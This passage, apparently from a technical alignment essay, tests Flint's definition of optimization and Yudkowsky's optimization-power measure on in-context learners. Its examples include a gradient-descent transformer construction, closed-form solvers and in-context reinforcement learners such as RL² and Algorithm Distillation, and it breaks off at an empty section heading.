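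The construction recovers only when the change to the prediction matches the change to the error. In the last row of the table, both values correspond to w = 2.5, which gives a prediction of 2.5 and an error of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. That row is therefore the counterpart of overwriting w in the loop, and the following layers lower the prediction to 2.25, 2.125 and so on. For a query at x = 3, a matched change would add 3 to the prediction for every 1 it subtracts from the error.

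No layer uses p because von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues leave the query out of the tokens that attention sums over. Including it would not help much. After the first layer, the query slot would act like an example's error slot, and because it started at 0, the network would fit the query as though its label were 0. With the single example (1, 2), the prediction would settle at 1, halfway between the two labels. Adding 1 to the prediction would then shift the final answer by ½. With nine examples at x = 1, 0.9 of that added 1 would remain in the final answer.

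More examples do protect the network against a change to a single error slot. With ten examples at x = 1, adding 1 to one of their errors moves the final prediction by only 0.1. Some changes make no difference to the prediction. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), adding 2 to the first error and subtracting 1 from the second has no effect. The layers respond only to slope, and these two changes have no overall slope because 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0.

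These differences don't appear in an undisturbed run. Flint's account is based on where a system ends up, but to apply it to a forward pass, an experimenter has to change activations between layers and know which ones to change together. Someone who changed only the prediction slot would wrongly conclude that the network does not converge on anything, although it corrects every change that amounts to a new value of w.

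The other learners in the running example do not recover from a disturbance in any direction. The closed-form solver divides Σxy = 2 by Σx² = 1. Adding 1 to the numerator or to the result makes the output 3, and no later step corrects it. Similarly, the copier passes on a changed label, and the lookup table passes on a changed entry.

### Which states count as the target?

In the construction, every state with e = 0 is a resting point, and p + e determines which one the network approaches. If the target is the single state with p = 2 and e = 0, the network recovers only from changes that keep p + e at 2. If the target is every state with e = 0, the network recovers from all the changes in the table, because the error always shrinks to zero. Flint's definition allows the wider target. For example, a tree that loses a branch will grow into a different shape, but Flint counts every fully grown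 shape as part of the target set.

After a mismatched change, the error signal can be zero while the prediction is wrong. One could therefore say that the network reliably drives its error signal to zero but doesn't reliably converge on the right answer. Accurate prediction, the narrower target, seems the better choice, since the error signal matters only as a means to it.

The triviality problem arises for targets too. *Defining optimization* points out that, whatever path a system takes, one could argue that the system was optimizing for its exact outcome. It does not consider this a serious challenge, but expects a good definition to clarify the matter. Disturbances largely clarify it here, because if a disturbed run ends somewhere else, as it does for the billiard balls, the original outcome was not a target.

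The size of a network's basin of attraction depends on how we describe its states. Suppose each layer also reset a thousand unused slots to 0. The network would recover from disturbances in a thousand extra dimensions, but it would not learn any better. So counting the dimensions in which a network recovers is informative only if those dimensions affect its answers.

### The edge of the basin

The layers converge from any starting value of w if the example's input x is between −2 and 2 and is not 0. Each layer multiplies the error by 1 − ½x², which shrinks the error only in that range. At x = 3, the factor is −3.5, so the error grows with every layer even without a disturbance.

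Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues observed this kind of limit in a single linear attention layer trained on inputs between −1 and 1. When they tested it on wider ranges, its error grew quickly, and so did the error of one gradient step with a step size tuned to the original range. The layer and the gradient step matched both inside and outside the training range, which is good evidence that the layer had learned the gradient step together with its limits.

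A forward pass also has a fixed number of layers. In a ten-layer version of the running example, a matched change of 1 after the second layer leaves a final error of about 0.002. The same change after the ninth layer leaves an error of about 0.5, because only one layer remains to correct it. Flint suggests that we could define an optimizing system relative to a time limit, since every physical system eventually runs down. Transformers need such a limit more immediately, because a forward pass ends after its last layer. We must also treat the target as a range around 2, because even an undisturbed run reaches only 1.998.

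A reader reviewing Flint's essay in the comments below it argues that "despite perturbations" is redundant, because a system that reaches the target from everywhere in its basin must also reach it after any disturbance that doesn't push it out of the basin. That is correct for a ball in a valley, where the same laws apply at every moment. But in a forward pass, the network may be able to correct a state at the second layer but not the same state at the ninth, so recovery from a late disturbance is an additional requirement.

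### Skipping layers and repeating them

Matched changes are difficult to make in a trained network because its slots are unlabeled. In the construction, skipping a whole layer avoids this problem. Both p and e keep their earlier values, so the total stays at 2 and the later layers still approach the right answer. Skipping one layer out of ten removes a single step and doubles the final error from about 0.002 to 0.004. Interpretability researchers call switching off a component "ablation", and they call it "self-repair" when later components compensate for the loss.

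Switching off part of a layer can shift the prediction in a way that later layers don't correct. Suppose the third layer reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.25 as usual but doesn't update the prediction. The prediction and error then add up to 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, and the network ends there. If the third layer instead updates the prediction but not the error, they add up to 1.75 + 0.5 = 2.25, and the network ends at that value. So if a network doesn't recover from an ablation, it may be because the ablation broke the link between the prediction and error slots, and the network would otherwise converge.

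Removing a component may have little effect because the component never contributed much, so a small effect alone does not show that the network repaired itself. Recovery requires later layers to do more than they would have done otherwise. In the construction, skipping the third layer doubles the contribution of every later layer, so the fourth adds 0.25 to the prediction instead of 0.125. A network that always added fixed amounts of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on would give the same answer with all its layers, but would end at 1.75 without the third.

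Looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly, most closely resemble Flint's square-root program. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues trained linear attention networks that applied one layer two or ten times. Both closely matched GD++, the variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs. But the network that applied one layer ten times performed worse than a network of only five layers with separate weights. Separate layers can each have their own step size, which suits a network that must answer after exactly five steps. Training for accuracy at a fixed depth can thus favor a design less like Flint's program, since each layer follows a different rule.

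In another experiment, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues trained a single layer to make one good update, then applied it repeatedly. Its predictions soon diverged, as did those of plain gradient descent with the best step size for a single step. When they multiplied each update by 0.75, both methods reduced the error over 50 repetitions.

A step size that works well for one step can cause divergence when the step is repeated. Suppose a context holds one example, with x = 1 in nine tasks out of ten and x = 2 in the tenth. The step size that minimizes the average squared error in w after one step, starting from w = 0, is the average of x² divided by the average of x⁴, or 1.3/2.5 = 0.52. When x = 1, each step multiplies the error by 0.48. When x = 2, each step multiplies it by −1.08, so the size of the error grows by only 8% in one step but is about 47 times as large after 50. Scaling the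 step size by 0.75, to 0.39, changes the factor for x = 2 to −0.56, so the error shrinks.

The unscaled layer therefore takes a gradient step, but repeating it does not produce an optimizing system for every task it was trained on. Showing that the layer performs gradient descent is not enough to show that the network converges on a target, because the step size and the number of repetitions also have to be right.

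### One corrupted example in a growing context

If time is measured along the sequence instead of through the layers, the natural disturbance is a mislabeled example. Suppose every example is (1, 2) except one, which is (1, 5). The least-squares estimate is the average label, which is 2 + 3/n after n examples. It is 2.3 after ten examples and 2.03 after 100, so the wrong label's influence fades.

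The effect of a wrong label on least squares fades much more slowly than a disturbance to the gradient loop. Each step of the loop halves the remaining error, so an error of 1 falls below 0.01 in 7 steps and an error of 1,000 does so in 17. If one label is wrong by 1, least squares needs 100 examples to bring its estimate within 0.01 of the right value, and if the label is wrong by 1,000, it needs 100,000.

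A bad example with a large input takes even more examples to correct. If the bad pair is (10, 0) and all the others are (1, 2), the estimate after n examples is 2 − 200/(n + 99). It takes 1,901 examples to get within 0.1 of the right answer, compared with 30 when the bad example is a label of 5 at x = 1. Least squares can eventually recover from an error of any size, but the context window may end long before it does.

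A learner can recover faster by giving less weight to old examples. One that moves its estimate halfway to each new label would jump from 2 to 3.5 on seeing the 5, then return to within 0.05 of 2 after five good examples. But it discounts old good examples just as quickly. If the labels had random noise of variance 1, the variance of its estimate would never fall below ⅓, whereas the variance of the ordinary average of n labels would be 1/n. The best weighting depends on whether the learner should expect occasional bad examples, a changing rule, or neither.

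The copier may never recover. If the context contains (3, 9) and the query is x = 3, it answers 9, however many correct examples at other inputs come later. The lookup table has no answer unless someone stored that particular corrupted context. Least squares also fails to recover if the corruption continues. If one in every ten labels is a 5, its estimate settles around 2.3, and more examples do not help. The spurious pairs in the regression experiment of von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues were a continuing disturbance of this kind.

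We could also disturb the learner's memory rather than its input. A solver that keeps running totals of xy and x², as the mesa-layer does in effect, holds 8 and 4 after four examples of (1, 2). If we add 1 to the first total, the estimate rises from 2 to 2.25, and after 100 examples it is still 2.01. For this solver, a memory fault has the same effect as a corrupted label. An ordinary transformer keeps the activations of earlier tokens and calculates each new prediction from them. If no later position uses one of its predictions, overwriting that prediction doesn't affect the next one, so the unchanged output isn't evidence of recovery.

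### A target that the data set

Flint's definition requires the target set to stay the same when something disturbs the system. Whether an in-context learner meets this requirement depends on how we describe its target. If the target is "the estimate is 2", changing the labels to 3 moves the learner away from it. If the target is "the estimate matches the rule behind the examples", the learner still approaches the same target, but with a delay. After ten examples labeled 2 and ten labeled 3, the least-squares estimate is 2.5, and once there are 90 labeled 3, it is 2.9.

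The second description fits the rest of the account better. Flint insists on analyzing closed systems, so the source of the examples has to be part of the system, and a target can then be defined by the relation between the source and the estimate. Similarly, we say that a thermostat brings the room to whatever temperature the dial is set to.

This allows targets that depend on the data, but it doesn't make every learner an optimizing system. The copier's output equals the nearest example's label in every context, but the copier doesn't move towards this condition from a wider set of states, or return to it if we change its output. It satisfies the condition whenever it answers, as the bottle cap keeps water in a bottle that is already full. Within a forward pass, the closed-form solver likewise satisfies the condition "the output equals the least-squares answer" without converging on it.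 It can converge only along the sequence, on the rule that generated the examples.

On the first description, in-context learners are extremely retargetable, because changing a single label gives the gradient descender a new answer to converge on. The gradient descender's objective is much harder to change. Flint imagines flipping a sign in the robot's code so that it pushes the ball to the top of the valley. If we flip the sign of every update in the construction, the errors go 2, 3, 4.5 and keep growing, so the network has no target. The network also divides fairly clearly into fixed weights and the activations they change, which makes it dualistic in Flint's sense. But it can still converge after some changes to the weights. For example, increasing the step size from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the running example converge faster.

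### Solvers that take no path

One objection is that some optimization methods, like the closed-form solver's, don't move gradually towards an answer. To minimize ½(2 − w)², a program can calculate the slope, w − 2, set it to zero, and solve for w. Flint himself describes an optimization algorithm as a program that, given an objective and a set of candidates, outputs a solution or an approximation to one. The one-step program fits this description, which doesn't require a program to approach its answer gradually. As with the mechanistic test, it seems odd to exclude the more accurate method.

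The definition requires the path to lead back to the target after a disturbance. The one-step program doesn't meet this requirement, because it gives the wrong answer if we overwrite an intermediate result. A defender could reply that the program takes time to run, so the computer does follow a path from an initial state to a final one. Running any program produces such a path, so this isn't enough to meet the definition.

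An apparently one-step solver may also contain smaller processes that converge, since computers often divide or find square roots by repeated approximation. The layered method that von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues proposed for their deeper networks, for example, replaces a division with a series of steps. To calculate 1/0.5 this way, one could keep a running total and add 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, or one could repeat u ← 1 + ½u. Both methods give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approach 2. If we add 1 after the second value, the running total approaches 3, while the repeated formula returns to 2. Two networks could therefore produce the same intermediate values in every layer when undisturbed and still get different verdicts.

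In the second method, only the result of a division converges. An optimizing system inside a learner may therefore have a different target from the learner as a whole, so finding such a system is not enough to identify the learner's overall objective.

The simplest reply is to accept that one-step solvers are not optimizing systems, because the term refers to self-correcting processes and not to everything that produces optimal answers. This reply seems the most honest, but it limits what the account can be used for. Flint's definition separates the right cases if we care about whether an intervention on the network's activations will last, but it separates cases we would want to treat alike if we care about in-context learners because of how good their answers are.

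### Convergence without learning

The reader's review below Flint's essay raises a different objection, that the definition leaves out learning. The reviewer's formula is "agency = optimization + learning". On this view, an agent can steer any world in a class towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. If we leave out learning, we have to group the risks of AI with pandemics and runaway global warming, which also involve processes that continue in one direction, but which need very different solutions.

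Flint treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems. He counts a tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent. The reviewer acknowledges that Flint makes this distinction but complains that he doesn't explain what it consists of.

In-context learners have at least part of what the reviewer finds missing. The same weights can handle w = 2, w = 3 or w = −7, and the network must infer from the context which rule applies. But success across a class of environments can't be the whole difference between a learner and a ball rolling downhill, because the ball also reaches the bottom of many different valleys without being set up for a particular one. Unlike the ball, a learner can use what it has inferred for more than one purpose. For example, the gradient descender can answer any query from the pair (1, 2).

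Learning and convergence are separate properties, as the running example shows. The closed-form solver learns the rule from its examples but does not correct a disturbed calculation. A program that repeats w ← w + ½(2 − w), with the number 2 written into its code, recovers from any change to w but learns nothing. The gradient descender has both properties if its step size suits the examples and enough layers remain for it to recover.

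## How many bits of optimization does an in-context learner exert?

Flint's account tests how reliably a system reaches its target, but not how unlikely it would be to reach that target by chance. *Defining optimization* acknowledges that most people find optimization interesting because it is surprising, and that a simple system settling into a resting state is not an impressive example. Yudkowsky's optimization power measures improbability instead of reliability.

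To calculate it, we need a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes, and a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome in the absence of optimization. The optimization power of an outcome x is

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the default distribution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, gives the example of someone who achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the default probability is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. Each further bit halves the default probability. In *Optimization*, an earlier essay from 2008, Yudkowsky notes that an optimizer with 20 bits of power can hit a target that is one in a million.

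### Counting the bits layer by layer

In the running example, the context is (1, 2), the query is x = 1, and the right answer is 2. We can rank predictions by how close they are to 2. As a first default, suppose that, without the learner, the prediction would come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

After four layers, the gradient descender predicts 1.875, an error of 0.125. Predictions at least as good lie between 1.875 and 2.125. The default probability of that range is 0.0136, or about 1 in 74, so the score is 6.2 bits. The last column of the table uses a different default, centered on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

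| Layers passed | Prediction | Error | Bits, default centered on 0 | Bits, default centered on 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.125 | 6.2 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 1.992 | 0.008 | 10.2 | 4.0 |

With the first default, the network scores 1 bit before it has done anything, because half the default predictions are negative and therefore worse than 0. A prediction drawn at random from the default scores 1.44 bits on average, so a low positive score isn't evidence of optimization. Once the error is small, each layer adds about one bit because it halves the error.

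The closed-form solver outputs exactly 2. The probability that a normal distribution produces exactly 2 is zero, so the solver's score is infinite unless we fix a precision. If any answer within 0.001 counts as exact, the solver scores 13.2 bits, and each further decimal place adds 3.3. We could instead use the computer's precision and count every default prediction that rounds to 2. The same algorithm with the same answer then scores 26.6 bits if the computer stores predictions as standard 32-bit numbers, but only 10.6 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural networks.

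The second default represents someone who already has a good idea of the answer. About 79% of its predictions are at least as close to 2 as the gradient descender's after four layers, so the score falls to 0.3 bits. After eight layers, the score is 4.0 bits, instead of 10.2 with the first default. Both reductions are about 6 bits because changing the default subtracts a nearly constant amount when the learner is close to the target. The totals therefore depend on the default, but the gain from the last four layers hardly does (4.0 bits with the first and 3.7 with the second). For this reason, comparing two accurate learners is safer than quoting a score for either one.

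### What would the network have predicted otherwise?

To choose a default for a trained network, we could replace the trained weights with random ones, remove the examples from the context, or keep the examples but shuffle their labels.

Without the examples, the gradient descender always outputs 0, so its default is a single point, and any prediction with an error below 2 scores infinitely many bits. A language model doesn't have this problem because it gives a probability to every possible next token. If it would give the right French translation a probability of 1/1,024 without the examples, producing that translation scores 10 bits. For the regression learner, we can use the rational learner's prior, the distribution of w in training, as the default.

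Suppose this distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that untrained networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 10. A trained learner is given one example at x = 1 and answers the query x = 1 to within 0.125. We can score the answer against the untrained network to get a total, and against the trained network without examples to get the part due to context. The difference is the part due to training.

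| Right answer | Total bits | Due to context | Due to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 9.8 | −3.1 |

Training moves the network's guesses towards 0 before it gets any in-context examples. This helps a lot when the right answer is 0 and very little when it is 2. When the right answer is 3, training makes a good guess less likely, so its score is negative and the score for the examples is higher than the total.

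This division depends on whether we add the training or the examples first. If we first give the examples to an untrained network, its predictions stay as scattered as before, because a network with random weights can't learn from examples. The context then contributes 0 bits, and training accounts for all 6.7. More exactly, when the right answer is 2, training alone contributes 0.5 bits, examples alone contribute nothing, and the other 6.2 bits require both.

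Yudkowsky describes a similar ambiguity in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue only had to write the program once, but Deep Blue has to optimize each game separately. The same issue arises when an in-context learner answers 100 queries from the same example. If the default draws a new w for every query, 100 answers with the accuracy of the four-layer network score 620 bits, but if it uses one w for every query, they score 6.2 bits, because a w close enough for one answer is close enough for them all.

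Shuffling the labels removes less information. Suppose the context is (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and the query is x = 1. The labels have six possible orders. Least squares gives 2 for the correct order and between 1.43 and 1.86 for the others, so the exact answer has a default probability of 1/6 and scores 2.6 bits. These bits measure only the gain from matching each label to its input, since even a shuffled context shows how large the labels are. They exclude the contribution of training, because the default uses the same trained weights. If every example were (1, 2), shuffling would change nothing and the score would be 0, even though the network would still have learned w from its context.

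The trained network with no examples in its context seems the best default baseline for judging whether a network optimizes in context. In-context learning leaves the weights alone, so a fair comparison should change only the context. Random weights are a better baseline for measuring what training achieved, and shuffled labels are better for testing whether the network uses the relation between inputs and labels.

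### Same answers, same bits

At x = 1, the closed-form solver, the copier and the lookup table all output 2, so they get the same score under any shared default. They differ at x = 3, where the right answer is 6 and the lookup table has no answer to score. If the default multiplies its random w by 3, the copier's answer of 2 scores about 2 bits, and the gradient descender's answer after four layers, 5.625, scores 6.2 bits.

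A program that prints 2 regardless of its context also gets the highest possible score when the right answer is 2. When the right answer is −1, it scores only 0.03 bits, while the four-layer gradient descender scores 5.0. We therefore have to average the score over many tasks to distinguish learning from a fixed output that happens to be right.

Two learners that give the same answer can get different scores if each is measured against its own default. With the shuffled context above, the copier returns the label now attached to x = 1. That label is 2 in two of the six orders, so the copier's correct answer scores 1.6 bits, compared with 2.6 for least squares. This difference is still behavioral, because it comes from how the two learners respond to other contexts.

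A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 post by Stuart Armstrong, finds this indifference to mechanism absurd. Subtracting two numbers is trivial, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding the true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. If we choose one problem of each kind so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, a pocket calculator program has the same optimization power as a machine that could solve one of the hardest families of problems in computer science. Someone replied to a similar complaint below *Measuring Optimization Power* that the measure depends on how small a target is, not on how hard it is for a particular kind of search to find. This position is consistent, but it means that we can't tell from the number of bits whether a learner searched at all.

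If a learner is only sometimes right, we also need to average its score. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the optimization power of an action as the expected score of its outcomes. With the two arms from the earlier comparison of agents and devices, and a fair coin as the default, picking the better arm scores 1 bit and picking the worse arm scores 0. The learner that is right 90% of the time therefore averages 0.9 bits, and one that picks the worse arm 90% of the time averages 0.1. Subtracting the coin's own average of 0.5 changes the scores of the two learners and the coin to 0.4, −0.4 and 0. The goal-directedness measure of MacDermott, Fox and colleagues gave both biased learners 0.53 bits, so the corrected score better distinguishes success from reliable failure.

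### Hard to find, but is it worth finding?

Armstrong's own objection is that the measure shows how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. We would not need to fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better. In the running example, the last four of the eight layers add 4 bits but reduce the squared error only from 0.016 to 0.00006, an improvement nobody would notice in most uses.

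One reply is that this is a fact about the problem, not a fault in the measure. If half of all solutions to a problem are at least 99% as good as the best, 1 bit of optimization gets nearly all the benefit and 100 more bits can't add much. This seems right as a defense of the definition, but anyone who wants to know how much a learner can affect the world also needs a second number for the size of the effect.

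Other commenters object that the measure ignores how much computation the optimizer uses. An exhaustive search with no time limit can get the highest possible score. For example, a program could draw predictions from the first default until one fell within 0.125 of 2, which would take about 74 draws on average and match the 6.2 bits of the four-layer gradient descender. The program would need about 1,200 draws to match the eight-layer network's 10.2 bits, whereas the gradient descender reaches that score with only four more layers.

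A participant in the 2012 discussion replies that the measure implicitly accounts for resource use, because a system that runs out of time before producing anything scores zero. The score then describes a particular system, with its hardware and deadline, rather than an abstract algorithm. This works well for transformers because they have a fixed number of layers.

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used, and equates intelligence with efficient optimization. If layers are the resource, the gradient descender scores 1.55 bits per layer after four layers and 1.28 after eight. A single closed-form layer scores 13.2 if we count answers within 0.001 as exact. The closed-form solver is far more efficient by this measure, but only the gradient descender could qualify as an optimizer under the mechanistic test.

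### Adding utilities

Yudkowsky's measure uses the order of the outcomes but not how much better one is than another. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that takes this into account, so that achieving the second best of three outcomes counts for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. This is hard because utilities have no natural zero or unit. If we double every utility or add 5 to each, the preferences stay the same, so the score should too.

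They considered measuring each utility relative to the worst outcome's. The score is then −log₂ of the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If eight equally likely outcomes have utilities from 0 to 7, the top two contribute 13 of the total 28, so the second-best outcome scores 1.1 bits.

This variant depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome can't happen. If we add a ninth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero, the second best scores 2.0 bits instead of 1.1. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel are right to reject the variant for this reason. However, under their formula, an imaginary bad outcome raises the score towards Yudkowsky's original 2 bits, because the differences among the other eight utilities become negligible. It doesn't make the score arbitrarily low, as they claim. The variant also fails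 the example that motivated it. With three equally likely outcomes, the second best always scores 0 bits, however good it is, because the worst contributes nothing.

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) connects utilities with bits differently. It shows that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the expected number of bits needed to describe the outcome under a model in which an outcome's probability grows exponentially with its utility. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits to describe an outcome with probability p, so outcomes with higher utility get shorter descriptions.

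Suppose the utility of a prediction is minus its squared error, and each extra unit of utility doubles the prediction's probability. Its description length is then its squared error plus a constant. The gradient descender starts with an error of 2, so its first four layers shorten the description by 3.98 bits and the next four by 0.016. This version measures how good the outcome is, as Armstrong wanted.

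It also gives the closed-form solver a finite score. Describing any real number exactly takes infinitely many bits, but johnswentworth explains in the comments that the infinite part is the same for every outcome, so we can set it aside and compare the rest. The solver's answer takes 4 fewer bits to describe than a prediction of 0.

But if we multiply the utilities by 10, the same answer saves 40 bits, although the preferences haven't changed. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conclude that the equivalence is sound but doesn't provide a useful measure of optimization, since it only relabels utility as bits.

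### If we know everything about the learner

Someone who has read the closed-form solver's weights and its context knows that it will output 2. If the default distribution reflects that knowledge, the solver scores 0 bits. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects that knowing more about a system would then make it objectively less of an optimizer. A programmer who wrote an optimization algorithm and knew where it would end up could no longer call it an optimization algorithm.

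The defender replies that the default describes what we would expect if there were no optimizer, so discovering one doesn't change the default. Learning how the solver works makes its answer unsurprising, but the answer is still as improbable as before, assuming there is no solver. The objector still dislikes a definition that depends on someone's beliefs, and compares it to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "there is an atom" predicts what we see. The defender answers that Yudkowsky offered a measure, not a definition, and that we can measure an object's length without defining objects as things that have length.

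Another participant thinks that working out the default is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but to build this into the default, we already have to know which outcomes are easy to reach in each place, and that is close to what we wanted to measure. This difficulty is serious for the world at large but less serious for in-context learners, because an experimenter can run the same network without its examples, or with random weights, and record what it predicts. The default then comes from an experiment rather than from someone's beliefs, although someone still has to choose the experiment.

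A high score is also weaker evidence for an optimizer than it seems. Yudkowsky writes that the measure fits directly into Bayesian updating, so highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimization processes. A commenter below *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that the score counts every outcome at least as good as the actual one, while Bayes' rule needs the probability of the actual outcome with and without an optimizer. For instance, if any optimizer would have achieved at least 100 bits, an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence against one. Similarly, an eight-layer gradient descender should score 10.2 bits in the running example, so a network that scores 6.2 isn't that gradient descender, however unlikely its answer would be by chance.

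The earlier learner that chose between two arms also shows the difference. Its nine right choices out of ten score 6.5 bits, because a fair coin has an 11/1,024 probability of getting at least nine right. The earlier odds favor the agent description by only 5.3 bits over the coin, and by 0 bits over a device that copies the favored arm. To rule out such rivals, Yudkowsky also requires that no better description of the system avoids mentioning optimization. For example, if a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing. He accepts that this condition depends on what the observer knows, so a sufficiently powerful mind might not need goals to describe even a human being.

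### Does a liver optimize a bank balance?

*The ground of optimization* discusses several difficult cases proposed by the AI researcher Daniel Filan, including his own liver. Without a liver, or with one that behaved at random, Filan couldn't earn money, and his bank balance would be much lower. If either alternative is taken as the default, his actual balance is improbably high, so the liver scores many bits for "a high bank balance". But nobody would say that a liver optimizes for that. Yudkowsky's extra condition excludes the liver less easily than the bottle cap, because a mechanical description of a liver is very long, while "a rigid object of this shape" is a short and complete description of the cap.

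The same thing can happen inside a transformer. Suppose the network in the running example needs a first layer to pair each input with its label, and its predictions fall back to the first default without that layer. The sequence networks of von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues combined neighboring states in much the same way. The pairing layer then scores 6.2 bits for an accurate prediction, the same as the whole network with four gradient layers, although it does no estimation. Every other indispensable part would also score 6.2 bits, so the scores of the parts can add up to far more than the score of the whole network.

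One could reply that the liver affects the bank balance only through Filan's health, so we should credit the liver with his health instead. Likewise, we could credit the first layer with pairing inputs and labels, and the later layers with the prediction. This seems sensible, but it requires us to know how each part produces its effects, which we can't learn from the number of bits. Filan thinks a definition of optimization should take the algorithm's internal details into account. We could also exclude the liver by Flint's criterion of recovery, since the liver does nothing to restore the balance if someone withdraws money from the account. Similarly, the pairing layer plays no part when the gradient layers correct a changed w.

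## What changes when the learner acts instead of predicting?

An in-context reinforcement learner acts instead of predicting, and its choices improve as its actions and the resulting rewards fill the context. *TR-ICRL* (2026) describes the field's underlying hypothesis that a forward pass through a fixed network carries out its own reinforcement learning procedure (trial-and-error learning from reward).

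Suppose a learner faces two buttons. One pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the learner sees only the result of the button it presses. As with the reports about two arms, a learner that starts with no preference needs to remember only n, the number of results that favor the left button (a payout on the left or a failure on the right) minus the number that favor the right. The odds that the left button is better are 9ⁿ to 1.

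### Two networks trained to learn from reward

In 2016, two groups trained recurrent networks to learn in this way. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) drew a new environment at random for each "trial", a series of episodes in that one environment. The network kept its memory between episodes and lost it when the trial ended. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over the whole trial. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this objective implicitly encourages early exploration, since the information gained can increase reward in later episodes.

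Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, gave their network its last action, the resulting reward and the time step as inputs. They trained it on 20,000 two-armed bandit problems of 100 presses each, then froze the weights and tested it on 300 new ones. The best training runs lost less reward than the standard algorithms Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, which computes the best possible strategy for such problems. Without the reward input, the network performed at chance.

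Duan and colleagues found similar results on a range of bandit problems. The table shows the average total reward on three of these problems, alongside the rewards from random pressing and from a greedy rule that always presses the arm with the best average so far.

| Problem | Random | Greedy | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 presses | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 presses | 49.9 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
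| 50 arms, 500 presses | 249.6 | 402.8 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

On the shortest problem, the greedy rule does about as well as the others, so a high reward on it isn't evidence of exploration. On the longest, RL² closes 88% of the gap between random pressing and the Gittins index, compared with 72% for the greedy rule. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) says that such training approximates the ideal Bayesian strategy if the network is expressive enough and training finds the global optimum. Training seems to have missed that optimum on the longest problem, since the same architecture matched the Gittins index when Duan and colleagues trained it to imitate the index's choices.

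Wang and colleagues claimed that their trained network's activity implements a second reinforcement learning algorithm, separate from the one that trained it. Hubinger and colleagues cited both papers in 2019 and wrote that such research "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research". They reported that Wang and colleagues reasoned that a network able to solve very varied environments without retraining must have its own internal learning procedure. This is an inference from behavior, but under the 2019 definition, behavior doesn't make a system an optimizer.

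Even if the inference is right, a learning procedure need not involve search. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) proposes that the activity of such networks acts as a belief about which task they are in. In the two-button problem, "it holds a belief about the task" and "it runs a learning algorithm" both refer to the same number, n. A network that updates n and presses the favored button learns from reward, but it fails the mechanistic test for the same reason as the closed-form solver.

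Wang and colleagues' two-step task gives a better hint of search. One action leads to place A 75% of the time and to place B otherwise, and a second action has the opposite odds. One place gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose the first action leads to B, and B gives a reward. A learner that only repeats rewarded actions would choose the first action again, while a planner would switch to the second, which is more likely to lead back to B. The network behaved like the planner, even though the algorithm that trained it doesn't plan. Wang and colleagues caution that other interpretations are possible. For example, the rule "if B gives a reward, take the second action" produces the same choices without comparing plans.

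### A network trained on other learners' histories

In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) produced an in-context learner without training it to get reward. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on many separate tasks and saved the full learning histories, from the first clumsy attempts to the final skilled ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these histories. Because the source algorithms improve over time, predicting their actions well means predicting slightly better actions than the ones already in the context.

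When the transformer acted for itself in new tasks, its rewards rose from episode to episode. In one environment, it had to find an invisible goal on a 9 × 9 grid, and the reward was the only sign that it had arrived. A second transformer, trained only on expert histories, mostly failed to learn in context. The first transformer needed a context of two to four episodes to become nearly optimal, because a shorter context doesn't include enough of the improvement across episodes.

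The transformer also performed well when the reward's location changed. In a ten-armed bandit, the reward was mostly under odd-numbered arms during training and mostly under even-numbered ones in the test. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB, the algorithm it had learned to imitate, and better than RL², so it can't simply have memorized that odd-numbered arms give the reward.

It also learned faster than the algorithms it imitated. Imitation can explain much of this speed, so the speed is only weak evidence that it was pursuing reward for itself. In one experiment, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of the source histories, which made the improvement from one episode to the next about ten times as large in the training data. A good imitator will reproduce that faster improvement.

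### Language models that see their own scores

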